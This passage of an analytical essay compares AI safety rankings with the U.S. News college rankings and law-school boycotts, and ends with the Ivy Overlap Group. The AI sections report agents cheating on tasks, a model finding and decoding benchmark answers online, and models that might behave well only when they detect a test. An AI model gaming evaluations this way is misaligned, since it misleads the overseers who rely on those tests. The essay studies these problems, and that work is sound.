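If a unit of cosmetic work raises the safety score k times as much as a unit of real work, each developer spends the following in equilibrium.

| | Real safety | Cosmetic safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety ranking | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Ranking, k = 2 or less | 40 | 0 | 60 |
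| Ranking, k = 3 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Ranking, k = 5 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Ranking, k = 10 | 22 | 18 | 60 |

When the score is hard to game, the second prize raises real safety spending by more than half. When k is 5, the ranking diverts money from performance but adds nothing to real safety. When k is higher than 5, the ranking reduces real safety spending, because cosmetic work takes money from safety as well as performance. If nobody acts on the ranking, the second prize is zero and the first row applies.

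Whether buyers will act probably depends on whom the danger threatens. An agent that deletes a colleague's files hurts the customer using it, so businesses have a good reason to check how often agents cheat. Kolter told TechCrunch that a company running an open-weight model for its own staff wants some assurance that the model behaves reasonably by default. Safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect strangers, and some customers may resent them if they also block harmless questions. Regulators would therefore have to reward developers for those safeguards. Neither ranking carries a legal penalty. The institute sets its indicators beside the relevant European and American rules only to give its experts context.

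Gray Swan's tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it affects sales. OpenRouter's records could give an early sign. If customers left Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash after December 1 even though prices hadn't changed and no replacement had come out, the cheating scores would be a plausible cause.

### Safety or general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that a safety score may mostly measure a model's general capability. They calculated a capability score for each of many models from the shared variation in ordinary benchmark results, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks tracked it. Some tracked it closely, including tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness. A developer could therefore make its model more capable and advertise the higher scores on these tests as progress on safety. A ranking built on such tests would reward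 spending on general capability, as other leaderboards do.

But some safety benchmarks don't rise automatically with ability, and the paper recommended using those. Gray Swan's results provide a rough check on whether its own tests meet that standard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Yet Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, while the rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with Claude models close behind. If both tests measured only ability, the same models should have led both.

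General ability may still explain part of the difference further down the list. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and open-weight models were also much worse than closed ones at resisting prompt injection. Open-weight models tend to be less capable, but their developers may also have done less safety training. A proper test would compare all 20 models' cheating rates with their ability scores.

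The objection applies less directly to the Future of Life Institute's index, since only four of its 37 indicators are sets of model benchmarks. But money could have a similar effect, because a rich developer can pay for more outside testing and a larger policy staff, whatever its attitude to risk.

### Rewarding disclosure

The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the top five in its ranking, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists that statement among the institute's own projects, so a company can improve its grade by supporting the institute's campaign.

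The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It can't verify what companies report, and it doesn't assess how much they spend on protecting their models from theft because they rarely disclose it. A developer that doesn't publish its good safety practices could therefore rank below one that has worse practices but documents them better.

Disclosure is useful in itself, because outsiders can't criticize a policy they haven't seen. The leaders' advantage also doesn't come only from information sharing, the domain that rewards openness most directly. If you leave out that domain and average the other five letter grades, the top four stay in the same order, as do the bottom three, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were 0.01 apart, swap places. But the experts relied on public documents in the other domains too, so leaving out one domain doesn't fully remove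 the effect of disclosure. Tests like Gray Swan's don't depend on what a developer chooses to publish, but they can't assess how a company protects whistleblowers or who can stop a release.

### Gaming a safety score

Developers can tune models for safety tests as they do for coding tests, but if all of them do it, the spending doesn't improve anyone's rank. Real safety work is useful even if the rankings stay the same, because it protects people outside the competition.

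Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they don't end up in training data. That helps, but a capable model may still detect that it is being tested. MIRI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was being tested on, then found and decoded the answers online. A model that can detect a safety test could behave well during the test and differently elsewhere. Developers could also use Gray Swan's private evaluations to fix real faults or to learn what its public tests reward.

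Cheating is hard to count because evaluators usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts known loopholes into coding tasks so that a program can record whether an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but a developer could train its model to avoid the planted loopholes without making it less likely to exploit others.

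## What American colleges spend to rise in the U.S. News rankings

AI safety rankings are too new to show how companies respond over decades, but American colleges have competed for places in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking for more than 40 years. U.S. News often changes its formula, which moves colleges up or down even when they haven't changed. This lets researchers separate the effects of rank and quality better than they can for AI models.

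### How U.S. News ranks colleges

The first ranking was based only on a survey of college presidents. U.S. News added statistics later in the 1980s. It now puts each college's figures on a common scale, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up. It ranks universities with doctoral programs separately from liberal arts colleges, which mostly teach undergraduates. *Reaching for the Brass Ring* (Ehrenberg, 2001) gives the weights for the 2001 edition, which were the same for both lists.

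| Measure | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Reputation among leaders of other colleges | 25% |
| Graduation rate and share of first-year students who return | 20% |
| Spending per student | 10% |
| Class sizes | 8% |
| Faculty pay | 7% |
| New students' test scores | 6% |
| New students from the top tenth of their high school class | 5.25% |
| Share of alumni who donate | 5% |
| Graduation rate compared with a predicted rate | 5% |
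| Share of applicants accepted, and share of those who enroll | 3.75% |
| Other facts about the faculty | 5% |

Spending per student and faculty pay made up 17% of the score, so a college could rise by spending more whether or not its students learned more. Tuition didn't count, so a college that cut both spending and tuition by $1,000 per student would have scored lower. Ehrenberg, an economist at Cornell University, recalls trustees berating its administration for not controlling costs as a business would. He told them that if Cornell alone cut spending, it would fall in the ranking and find it harder to attract strong students.

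For the reputation score, presidents, provosts and admissions deans rate other colleges from 1 to 5. They could help their own college by giving its closest rivals low marks. They also know the previous rankings, and *Getting on the Front Page* (2009) cites earlier research by Bowman and Bastedo which found that those rankings influence the ratings. A college that rises for any reason may therefore gain reputation, which helps it rise again. Arena reduces this problem for AI models by hiding their names until users have voted.

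U.S. News has gradually removed some of the measures that critics disliked. In 2003 it dropped the share of accepted students who enroll, and in 2018 it dropped the share of applicants accepted. The 2018 changes followed a *Politico* investigation that found the formula encouraged colleges to favor wealthier applicants, but Dobush's *U.S. News & World Report’s 2019 College Rankings Prioritize Economic Diversity* (2018) reports that the results barely changed. A larger revision in 2023 put more weight on social mobility and graduates' outcomes and stopped counting class size. Reputation still counted for 20% in the 2026 edition, according to UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*.

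In September 2026 U.S. News added a measure of graduates' earnings by major, and MIT replaced Princeton, which had been first for 15 years. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking* (2026) attributes the switch to the new formula, so Princeton may have fallen without getting any worse.

### What a better rank brings

In *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, Monks and Ehrenberg (1999) followed 30 selective private colleges and universities over 11 years. They compared each college with itself at different ranks, which removes the effect of lasting differences between colleges, such as Harvard's fame, and they controlled for endowment and general trends. When a college fell one place, it accepted 0.4 percentage points more of its applicants the next year, and the share of accepted students who enrolled fell by 0.17 points. Average SAT scores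 also fell, by about 2.5 points for a drop from first to second but by almost nothing for a drop from 15th to 16th.

Colleges that fell in the rankings gave more financial aid rather than cutting their published tuition, perhaps because a lower published price would look like a sign of lower quality. A ten-place fall reduced the average price paid across all students by about 3%. For a college with 6,000 students paying an average of $20,000 each, that would eventually cost $3.6 million a year, or $360,000 per place. Monks told Education Week (2000) that the study did not find huge effects but did find "a consistent story."

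A college that improves could rise in the ranking and attract better applicants at the same time, which would make rank's effect on applicants look larger than it is. But many changes in rank were too sudden to reflect changes in the colleges themselves. Bryn Mawr, for example, fell from 5th to 23rd among liberal arts colleges between 1989 and 1990. Monks and Ehrenberg still couldn't fully rule out the problem, partly because admissions results also fed into the next year's rank.

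Bowman and Bastedo used a similar method on 56 universities and 56 liberal arts colleges, with admissions data from 1998 to 2005. Among the top 25 universities, each place gained brought 1.5% more applications. Universities ranked 26th to 50th gained no detectable benefit from moving up within that group. Liberal arts colleges also gained no detectable benefit from moving up within their top 50, except for a small rise in enrollment rates among the top 25.

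For liberal arts colleges, getting into the top 50 mattered most because it put them on the front page of the printed ranking. Applications then rose by 9.6%, and the acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Too few universities moved into the top 50 for a reliable comparison.

*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) provides the best evidence that applicants respond to the printed rank itself rather than to the information behind it. The study used natural experiments created by the way U.S. News presented its results. When U.S. News published numbered ranks, rising one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, a college's rank had no effect on applications, even though readers could see data on quality and an explanation of the method.

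AERA's *Study* (2014), a press release from the American Educational Research Association, describes another study, which found that being in the visible group of top 25 colleges was associated with 6% to 10% more applications, while exact rank made no difference.

In a report on college sports, Frank (2004) explains that extra applications are valuable because they let a college reject more people and gain prestige. They don't make the college richer directly, because tuition usually covers less than the cost of teaching a student. If one college uses its added selectivity and prestige to enroll more of the strongest students, other colleges must enroll fewer of them.

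### How colleges tried to climb

Colleges could look more selective without changing whom they taught. Ehrenberg gives the example of a college with 10,000 applicants that accepts 4,000 and enrolls 2,000. The college then introduces early decision, under which students apply to one college in the fall and promise to attend if accepted. It fills half its class this way and needs to accept only 2,000 others to fill the rest, so it accepts 3,000 students in total instead of 4,000.

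| | Before early decision | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Enrolled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of applicants accepted | 40% | 30% |
| Share of accepted students who enroll | 50% | 67% |

Early decision also gives some students an early answer from their first choice, and it gives the college students who want to be there. But students who need financial aid can't compare offers if they apply this way, so early applicants tend to come from richer families.

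Inviting applications from students with little chance of admission has no such benefits. The president of a large public university told Ehrenberg that the university discouraged these students from applying, but that trustees worried about its rank might force it to recruit them. The university would then pay to process the extra applications and reject more students. Colleges could also raise their reported SAT average by making the test optional, since students with low scores would tend not to submit them.

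Merit aid, which colleges award for achievement rather than financial need, helps them attract high-scoring students. Georgia Nugent, president of Kenyon College for ten years, told Washington Monthly that aid had shifted sharply from the poorest students to the richest, and that even she couldn't resist the trend at Kenyon. The very top colleges relied much less on merit aid. It made up only 2.5% of grants in 1998–99 at the group of elite colleges from which Monks and Ehrenberg drew their sample.

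Colleges could also improve their standing by adjusting class sizes, because U.S. News counted a class as small only if it had fewer than 20 students. Suppose a college has 100 students in five classes of 20, none of which counts as small. If it moves one student out of each of four classes and into the fifth, it has four classes of 19 and one of 24. Now 80% of its classes are small, although the average size is still 20. An official at Clemson University said at a conference in 2009 that the university had trimmed classes just above the limit while letting some large ones grow.

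Northeastern University in Boston combined this kind of tactic with real improvements. It ranked 162nd in 1996, when its new president, Richard Freeland, set out to reach the top 100 and had staff study the formula. *Boston* magazine reported in 2014 that Northeastern had capped more classes at 19 students and joined the Common Application, which lets students send one form to many colleges. The university also hired professors and built dormitories, and its graduation rate rose. It reached 98th in 2006 and the top 50 several years later. Particle.news' *U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges* puts it at 46th in the 2026 edition. Nobody can say how much of the climb came from better education and how much from fitting the formula.

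Colleges also choose which results to advertise. U.S. News publishes many specialized lists, including ones for value and innovation, so a college that drops on the main list may do well on another. In *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes*, Moody (2026) describes a "deluge" of celebratory press releases after the latest edition, some from colleges that had dropped.

### False figures at Columbia and Temple

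Columbia University rose from 18th in 1988 to second in 2021, according to The Sling. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an analysis arguing that several figures behind its rank were wrong. Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from the university's course listings that the share was between 63% and 67%.

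U.S. News removed Columbia from the list that July. In September Columbia admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods and lowered the class-size figure to 57%. U.S. News then ranked it 18th, where it had been in 1988. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students but did not admit wrongdoing.

The penalties were harsher at Temple University in Philadelphia, where staff at the Fox School of Business had falsified data. The school's online MBA ranked first in U.S. News for four years. In one year the school reported that every new student had taken the GMAT, a business school admissions test, when only about a fifth had submitted scores. Temple forced out the dean, Moshe Porat, in 2018. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. Temple paid about $5.5 million to settle with students and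 another $700,000 to the U.S. Department of Education.

Prosecutors said the false rank had brought the school millions of dollars in extra tuition. Students paid it partly because of a ranking they could not easily check, so the deception hurt them as well as the programs Temple overtook.

U.S. News now relies less on figures that colleges send it directly. Kelchen (2023) says in *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* that the magazine's promise not to use such data was "mostly true" for the 2023 list. Federal databases also depend on reports from colleges, but the government can fine a college that misreports.

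### How rankings changed law schools

U.S. News ranks law schools partly on new students' test scores and graduates' employment. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that law schools had reorganized much of their work around these numbers. They published their research in a 2007 paper and a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, drawing on more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students.

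Law schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Some placed applicants with lower scores in part-time programs, because U.S. News at first counted only full-time students. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record whether they had jobs, time they could have used to help students find work. Schools also sent glossy brochures to other law schools, whose deans and professors filled in the reputation survey.

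This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts when measured and unmeasured work compete for the same time. The interviews are better evidence of crowding out than anyone has for AI safety, because staff described how the ranking had changed their work. But they can't show how much money the schools shifted or what the schools would have done without a ranking. Competition for students and a weak job market for lawyers could have caused some of the same changes.

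### Winston's arms race and Frank's winner-take-all market

The economist Gordon Winston thought colleges would compete this way even without U.S. News. A college needs good students partly because students learn from one another, so its customers also help to make its product. Winston (2000), in *The Positional Arms Race in Higher Education*, argues that a college attracts them mainly through its subsidy:

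subsidy = educational spending per student − average tuition after aid

Suppose colleges A and B both charge $30,000 per student, but A spends $50,000 on each student and B spends $45,000. The difference between spending and price is a subsidy, worth $20,000 at A and $15,000 at B. If B raises another $6,000 per student from donors and spends it on teaching, its subsidy rises to $21,000, and some of A's best applicants may choose B. A can restore the original order by also spending $6,000 more per student. Both colleges then cost more to run, and neither attracts better students than before.

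Winston adds that colleges respond more to rivals below them than to rivals above. That makes sense if a college starts losing students when a rival overtakes it but keeps most of them when the leaders pull further ahead. B could also have increased its subsidy by cutting tuition, but Winston observes that colleges usually spend more instead. The U.S. News formula encouraged that choice because it counted spending and ignored price.

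In *Higher Education*, Robert Frank asks whether universities are "the ultimate winner-take-all market". John Maynard Keynes likened investing to guessing which contestant other people would pick in a beauty contest, and Frank argues that a student's choice of college similarly depends increasingly on what panels of experts think. Small differences in rank could then decide which colleges get the best students and professors, and colleges would keep bidding for both.

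Frank writes that applications fluctuate "sharply" after even minor changes in rank, but the later estimates are more modest, at 1% to 1.5% per place in the ranking. The top-ranked college also can't take the whole market, because its seats are limited and elite colleges have chosen not to add many. Blair and Smetters (2021), in *Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?*, report that total college enrollment has more than doubled since 1970, while elite colleges have barely grown and have accepted a smaller share of applicants. They explain this with a model in which colleges compete to be more selective than one another. A college that added seats would look less selective, so this competition can also hurt applicants by keeping seats scarce.

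It is uncertain how much competition for rank has raised the cost of college. In *Tuition too high?*, Pavlov and Katsamakas (2024) simulated two colleges competing for applicants, reputation and money. Tuition, debt and spending per student rose when the colleges competed on rankings, and also when they competed through better facilities, fundraising or academic excellence. All three fell only when the colleges ignored the rankings. The simulation shows how such a race could work, but the size of its effects depends on the assumptions. Pavlov and Katsamakas also cite research showing that tuition at selective private universities outpaced inflation by 2 to 3 percentage points between 1905 and 1965, before the first U.S. News list.

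### Which spending helped students

Few of the colleges' tactics fail students completely, but some come close.

| What colleges did | Effect on students if every college does it |
|---|---|
| Sought applicants in order to reject them | More students waste time and fees |
| Searched their data for favorable corrections | None, unless the old data misled applicants |
| Moved students to create classes of 19 | Little or none, since some classes get bigger |
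| Expanded early decision | Some get an early answer, but those who need aid can't compare offers |
| Offered more merit aid | High scorers pay less, while poorer students may get less aid |
| Raised faculty pay | A gain only if teaching improves or good professors stay |
| Hired more teachers and advisers | Smaller classes and more help to graduate |

The first three are the clearest waste. Merit aid mostly moves money between students, so it doesn't strictly cancel out, but it can leave the students who most need help worse off. Faculty pay is harder to judge. Ehrenberg saw a draft plan from a small college in the bottom quarter of its U.S. News list that proposed higher salaries simply to improve its rank. The draft didn't address whether students would benefit, or whether the money would help them more elsewhere. After he mentioned this to a trustee, the final plan no longer proposed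 spending more to improve the ranking.

Higher graduation rates are usually good for students, but a college can also raise its rate by making courses easier. U.S. News measures the rate and can't easily tell how a college raised it.

### The case for rankings

Defenders of rankings argue that they give families useful information about an expensive choice. Monks and Ehrenberg mention a survey in which two-thirds of parents of high-achieving students found the U.S. News list "very helpful" for judging quality. Luca and Smith's results can support this argument, since a simple ranked list reached people whom tables of data did not. But a ranking is useful only if it reflects quality, and Bowman and Bastedo cite a study of 14 research universities in which rank was a poor guide to how often students had the kinds of experience that help them learn.

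Students may also rely on rankings less than colleges fear. Art & Science Group's *'U.S. News' Rankings Not the 'Behemoth' Perceived* describes a survey in which students considered academic substance, cost and safety more important than rankings. Even students with high test scores rated the importance of rankings at 7.7, compared with about 8.5 for academic quality.

A second defense is that rankings push weak colleges to improve. NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* found that public colleges received more funding after U.S. News started to feature them, and other research links more money per student to higher graduation rates. The NBER study didn't test whether graduation rates rose at the colleges that got the money. Bowman and Bastedo's results also suggest that the pressure is uneven, since moving up a place raised applications most at universities already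 in the top 25.

Ehrenberg considers rankings more a symptom of competition than its cause, and he thinks colleges blame U.S. News for too much. The ranking formula doesn't stop colleges from cooperating to save money and spending the savings on students. For example, 15 colleges in the South created a shared classics department, in which a professor at one college could teach students at several others online. Each college had at most three or four classics professors, so sharing them gave students more courses to choose from without hurting any college's rank.

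## When universities leave the rankings

A college that thinks a ranking is harmful can refuse to help the company that publishes it. In the best-known case, Yale Law School announced on November 16, 2022, that it would stop sending data to U.S. News, and Harvard's law school followed the same day. Yale had come first in every law school ranking U.S. News had published, so a bad result could not explain its decision.

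### Yale's complaints and the new formula

In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (2022), Heather Gerken, the school's dean, wrote that the rankings formula penalized schools for supporting public service. Yale pays for fellowships that let new lawyers work for public interest groups, but U.S. News in effect counted the fellows as unemployed. New students' test scores and grades made up 20% of a school's score, which encouraged schools to give scholarships to high scorers instead of students in need. Gerken wrote that only Yale and Harvard still based aid entirely on need.

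Law school deans had been asking for changes for years. Less than seven weeks after Yale's law school left the rankings, U.S. News announced a new formula in a letter reprinted in Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023). U.S. News had by then spoken to more than 100 deans and other law school representatives.

| Yale's complaint | What U.S. News did in 2023 |
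|---|---|
| Fellowships paid for by the school counted for little | Gave full weight to long-term, full-time ones |
| Graduates studying for another degree counted as unemployed | Gave them full weight |
| The debt measure ignored loan forgiveness | Dropped the debt measure |
| Test scores and grades counted for too much | Cut the weight of test scores by more than half |
| Aid based on need counted for too little | Promised further talks |

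The formula also put much more weight on what happened to graduates, as these figures from Higher Ed Dive show.

| Measure | Weight in 2022 | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| New students' test scores | About 11% | 5% |
| Jobs ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Passing the bar exam eventually | 0% | 7% |

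U.S. News also stopped counting spending per student. Schools could easily manipulate that figure, according to *The US News T14 Is Dead* (Benjamin, 2026). Dropping it removed a reward for spending that could cancel out when rival schools also spent more. TaxProf Blog reports that Derek Muller, a law professor who studies the rankings, saw a drawback in the change because law schools negotiating with their universities could no longer say that a bigger budget would directly raise their rank.

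The new treatment of fellowships may have given schools another way to buy rank. If a school with 200 graduates gives fellowships to 10 who would otherwise be jobless, its employment rate rises by 5 percentage points. The fellows may do valuable work, but rich schools can afford far more fellowships.

### Who left and who stayed

Yale Alumni Magazine reported that 16 of the 196 ranked law schools had followed Yale by early December 2022. TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* names 25 that had left by mid-January, and the headlines listed there put the count at 42 by February 10.

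Of those 25 schools, 13 were in the top 15. Only 6 of the roughly 85 schools ranked 16th to 100th had left, and only 6 of the roughly 96 ranked below them. Each school seems to have decided for itself. Fordham's dean told The Harvard Crimson that the boycott wasn't coordinated, and U.S. News said it had no warning from Yale or Harvard.

The University of Chicago, ranked third, and Cornell, ranked 12th, kept sending data. Cornell's dean, Jens David Ohlin, agreed that the rankings distorted schools' decisions but thought leaving was pointless. U.S. News is a journalistic enterprise, he wrote, and "they don't need anyone's permission, including mine, to publish a ranking". ABA Journal's *Which law schools are now boycotting US News rankings?* quotes his message and reports that UCLA, ranked 15th, left on November 22, four days after the *New York Times* quoted the school's interim dean on the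 risks of leaving. By then, nine of the top 14 schools had left.

Medical schools followed in January 2023, starting with Harvard's, which was first in the research ranking. Harvard Medical School's *HMS Withdraws From U.S. News & World Report Rankings* describes its dean's objections as "more philosophical than methodological", so a better formula might not have brought the school back. Columbia's medical school left too. The University of Pennsylvania's had already submitted that year's figures, but announced on January 24 that it would stop from 2024. Perelman School of Medicine's *Announcement Regarding Participation in U.S. News & World Report Medical School Rankings* (2023) cites both the other medical schools and the law schools.

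### Why the law schools stayed on the list

The American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, requires them to publish figures on admissions, bar exam results and graduates' jobs. The interim dean of UCLA's law school estimated that U.S. News could get 80% of its data without the schools' help. For its 2023 ranking, U.S. News used the public figures for every school, whether or not the school cooperated, and dropped measures those figures didn't cover.

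After the U.S. News letter, a school in the middle of the list could stop filling in the survey without losing its place. Two days after the letter, Simons (2023) announced in *Why St. John's Law Will No Longer Report ABA Data Separately* that St. John's, ranked 84th, was withdrawing. About half of the 42 schools that had left by February did so after the letter.

Leaving still had small disadvantages. U.S. News published less detailed profiles of schools that didn't respond and discarded their votes in the survey where law schools rate one another. About 60 schools didn't submit data in 2023. Muller compared their ratings with everyone else's in *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores?*, a post on his blog, Excess of Democracy. The average rating of the 60 fell by 0.043 points, while the average for the other 130 or so fell by less than 0.01. Eight schools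 had the largest drop, 0.2 points, and five of them had left. Other schools may have disapproved of the boycott, but the lost votes could also explain the difference if the schools that left had rated themselves or one another generously.

### Ranks, cooperation and admissions since 2022

Leaving had little effect on the ranks of the top law schools. The 13 schools in the top 15 that left had an average rank of 8.0 in 2022 and 8.1 in 2026, based on the 2026 ranks in ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*. The University of Pennsylvania rose from sixth to joint fourth, even though 2026 was the fourth year since it announced it would stop submitting data (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026). Georgetown fell from 14th to 18th. Yale dropped to joint second after 36 years in first place, alone or tied.

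The new formula explains these changes better than any punishment for leaving. Muller warned in December 2022 that U.S. News might drop the spending figures because they weren't public, and noted that Yale and Harvard did especially well on them. Lower down the list, schools that had done badly under the old formula gained. Florida International University, for example, rose nearly 40 places in 2023, to 60th.

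Cooperation has partly recovered. ABA Journal's *Shake-up in US News' 2024 law school rankings* reports that 144 schools answered the survey for the 2024 edition. For the 2026 edition, 157 of 198 answered and 41 did not. Not all of the 41 were part of Yale's boycott, because a few schools had already been refusing to send data for years, without attracting much attention.

The effect on admissions is harder to see. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared changes in law schools' ranks with changes in the test scores and grades of the next year's entering students. The two were at best very weakly related, and schools that rose sometimes did slightly worse. They conclude that applicants largely ignore changes in rank and that law schools can too.

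That conclusion may go too far. A school that falls can spend more on scholarships to keep enrolling high-scoring students, as the private colleges that Monks and Ehrenberg studied seem to have done. Its new students' scores would then stay the same even though the fall cost it money. Ranks also fluctuate more under the new formula, so applicants may sensibly ignore a jump that could reverse the next year.

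Law schools have less reason to compete for test scores than before. U.S. News counts only the median score of new students, and in TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates, Class Sizes* (2026) Muller calls chasing a higher median "mostly a waste of a school's time". When applications surged, scores at the 25th percentile of the class rose faster than the medians. Weaker students are the most likely to fail the bar exam, which now matters a great deal. This change looks useful because more students may qualify as lawyers, even if no school rises in the ranking.

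Total scholarship spending rose roughly in line with inflation. That figure doesn't show whether schools moved money from high scorers to students in need, which was one of Yale's main aims.

### Reed College and the 2007 letter

Reed College, a liberal arts college in Oregon, stopped cooperating with the U.S. News college ranking in 1995. Its experience was much worse than Yale's. Reed College's *College Rankings* explains that U.S. News filled in certain missing figures for colleges that didn't respond by assuming they were one standard deviation below the average. In a formula that adds up weighted, standardized scores, the penalty on each such measure is

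loss in score = weight of the measure × (true distance above the average in standard deviations + 1)

The rule hurt strong colleges most and could help weak ones that didn't report their data. For a measure with a weight of 10%, a college 1.5 standard deviations above the average would lose 0.25 points, an average college would lose 0.10, and a college 1.5 standard deviations below the average would gain 0.05.

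Three Reed students later tried to reconstruct the 2019 ranking. They estimated that Reed would have ranked 38th, instead of 90th, if U.S. News had applied its own formula to the college's true figures (Lydgate, 2019, *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*). But colleges that didn't report weren't ranked too low as a group, and Reed was the only one significantly below its expected place in both 2009 and 2019.

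In 2007 a group of liberal arts college presidents took a more limited step, signing a letter that promised not to fill in the U.S. News reputation survey or use their rank in advertising. *Of Reputation and Rankings*, by the president of Lewis & Clark, another Oregon college, explains a similar choice. The college, then ranked 79th, would keep sending statistics but stop rating other colleges. It accepted that its rank might fall because friendly colleges had also stopped rating others. Its law school would still cooperate fully with the rankings.

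The letter didn't end the survey, which still counts towards a college's score. One critic, quoted in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, warned that families might think the colleges had something to hide. She preferred to give the same data to a nonprofit that would let students decide what mattered.

### Leaving the world rankings

Several universities have also withdrawn from the international rankings, but whether they are still ranked depends on who controls the data. Utrecht University in the Netherlands stopped supplying figures in September 2023 and disappeared from the *Times Higher Education* ranking. The university says that QS, another large ranking company, continued to rank it without its help, as did several others.

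Utrecht University argues in *Why UU is missing in the THE ranking* that rankings put too much stress on competition and that collecting the data takes universities a lot of time. If every university does this work, none gains a lasting advantage from it. The University of Zurich, which left the *Times Higher Education* ranking in 2024, argues that rankings can lead universities to publish more papers instead of better ones. Sorbonne University in Paris stopped submitting data to the same ranking from 2026 and now uses open databases to assess its research.

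Other universities had left earlier. According to IREG Observatory, six Indian Institutes of Technology have boycotted the *Times Higher Education* ranking since 2020 over a lack of transparency, and three Chinese universities reportedly left all international rankings in 2022.

| Ranking | What happened to those that stopped reporting |
|---|---|
| U.S. News law schools | Stayed on the list, based on public data |
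| U.S. News medical schools, 2023 | Stayed if U.S. News had figures from the year before; otherwise dropped off |
| U.S. News colleges | Stayed, with some figures set below average, by Reed's account |
| *Times Higher Education* | Dropped off the list |
| QS | Stayed on the list |

### Who can afford to leave first

The top schools can leave most easily because applicants and employers already know them. Muller argues in *What does the endgame look like for law schools refusing to participate* (Excess of Democracy, 2022) that schools in the middle are harder to tell apart, so they need the ranking to show who their peers are. He thought the lowest-ranked schools also had little to lose, since it hardly matters whether a school is 110th or 124th. But as of mid-January, schools below 100th were no more likely to have left than those in the middle.

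Schools that leave a ranking may still care about their rank. Muller, who votes in the reputation survey, still received promotional material from law schools that had announced they were leaving. He also cites Paul Caron, who runs TaxProf Blog and observed that many of the early leavers had recently fallen in the ranking. Some may have left partly to force a change in the formula.

Famous schools that boycott a ranking embarrass its publisher but withhold little data. Mid-ranked schools could withhold much more, but their boycott is harder to organize because each school risks falling behind similarly ranked schools that keep taking part. Leiter Reports' *A boycott of USNews.com will only succeed if most law schools* (2022) predicted that losing 15 or 20 schools wouldn't matter, while losing 100 or 150 could cause a "logistical crisis". Even a boycott that large might only have delayed the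 law school ranking, since the figures were public. Law schools could have done more damage by refusing to rate one another, although U.S. News also surveys lawyers and judges.

Changing the formula was easier than ending the ranking because it let U.S. News answer the schools' complaints and keep its readers. Many of those readers want a ranking. In a 2024 survey of nearly 400 people planning to study law, 53% disagreed that having no rankings at all would be a positive development, and 37% agreed. Schools that rise under a new formula also gain a reason to defend it.

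### Refusing to be ranked in AI

AI developers have even less power than Yale to stay off a ranking. Anyone can buy access to a publicly sold model, test it and publish the score. Arena can rank a model without figures from its developer or votes from rival developers.

OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores is the clearest case of a leading developer abandoning a benchmark. But OpenAI recommended a replacement, so developers could keep competing on a different test. Outsiders could also still run SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's models.

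xAI's refusal to answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey resembles Reed's case more closely, since the institute still graded the company and counted its silence against it. Developers do control access to unreleased models and to records of their safety work, so they could keep evaluators from assessing either. The largest developers also have a kind of influence over Arena that Yale lacked over U.S. News, because Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. If several stopped buying, Arena could lose a good deal of income. They could use that threat to demand that it publish how many private variants each developer tests, but the developers with the most to spend on evaluations are also the ones that can afford the most variants.

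## The Overlap Group and antitrust limits on agreements to compete less

A college can leave a ranking on its own, but it may break the law if it agrees with rival colleges to compete less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute from 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. For three decades, a group of elite colleges agreed not to outbid one another for students. The legal fight over their agreement suggests how courts might treat a similar one between AI developers.

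### How Overlap worked

In 1958 MIT and the eight Ivy League universities formed the Ivy Overlap Group, named after the students who had applied to more than one of them. The Third Circuit appeals court's ruling in *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I* (1993) describes the group's rules. Members gave aid only to students who needed it, which ruled out the merit aid that colleges use to attract high scorers and rise in the rankings. They also shared applicants' financial details and used a common formula to calculate what each family could pay. Members still reached different figures for some students, so officials met every April to agree on one.

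Suppose a year at either of two member colleges cost $25,000, roughly MIT's price in 1991. If one college thought a family could pay $8,000 and the other $10,000, they would have offered $17,000 and $15,000 in aid. At the meeting they might settle on $9,000, and each would then offer $16,000. Each college still decided how much of the aid came as grants rather than loans or campus work, so one offer could remain better than the other.

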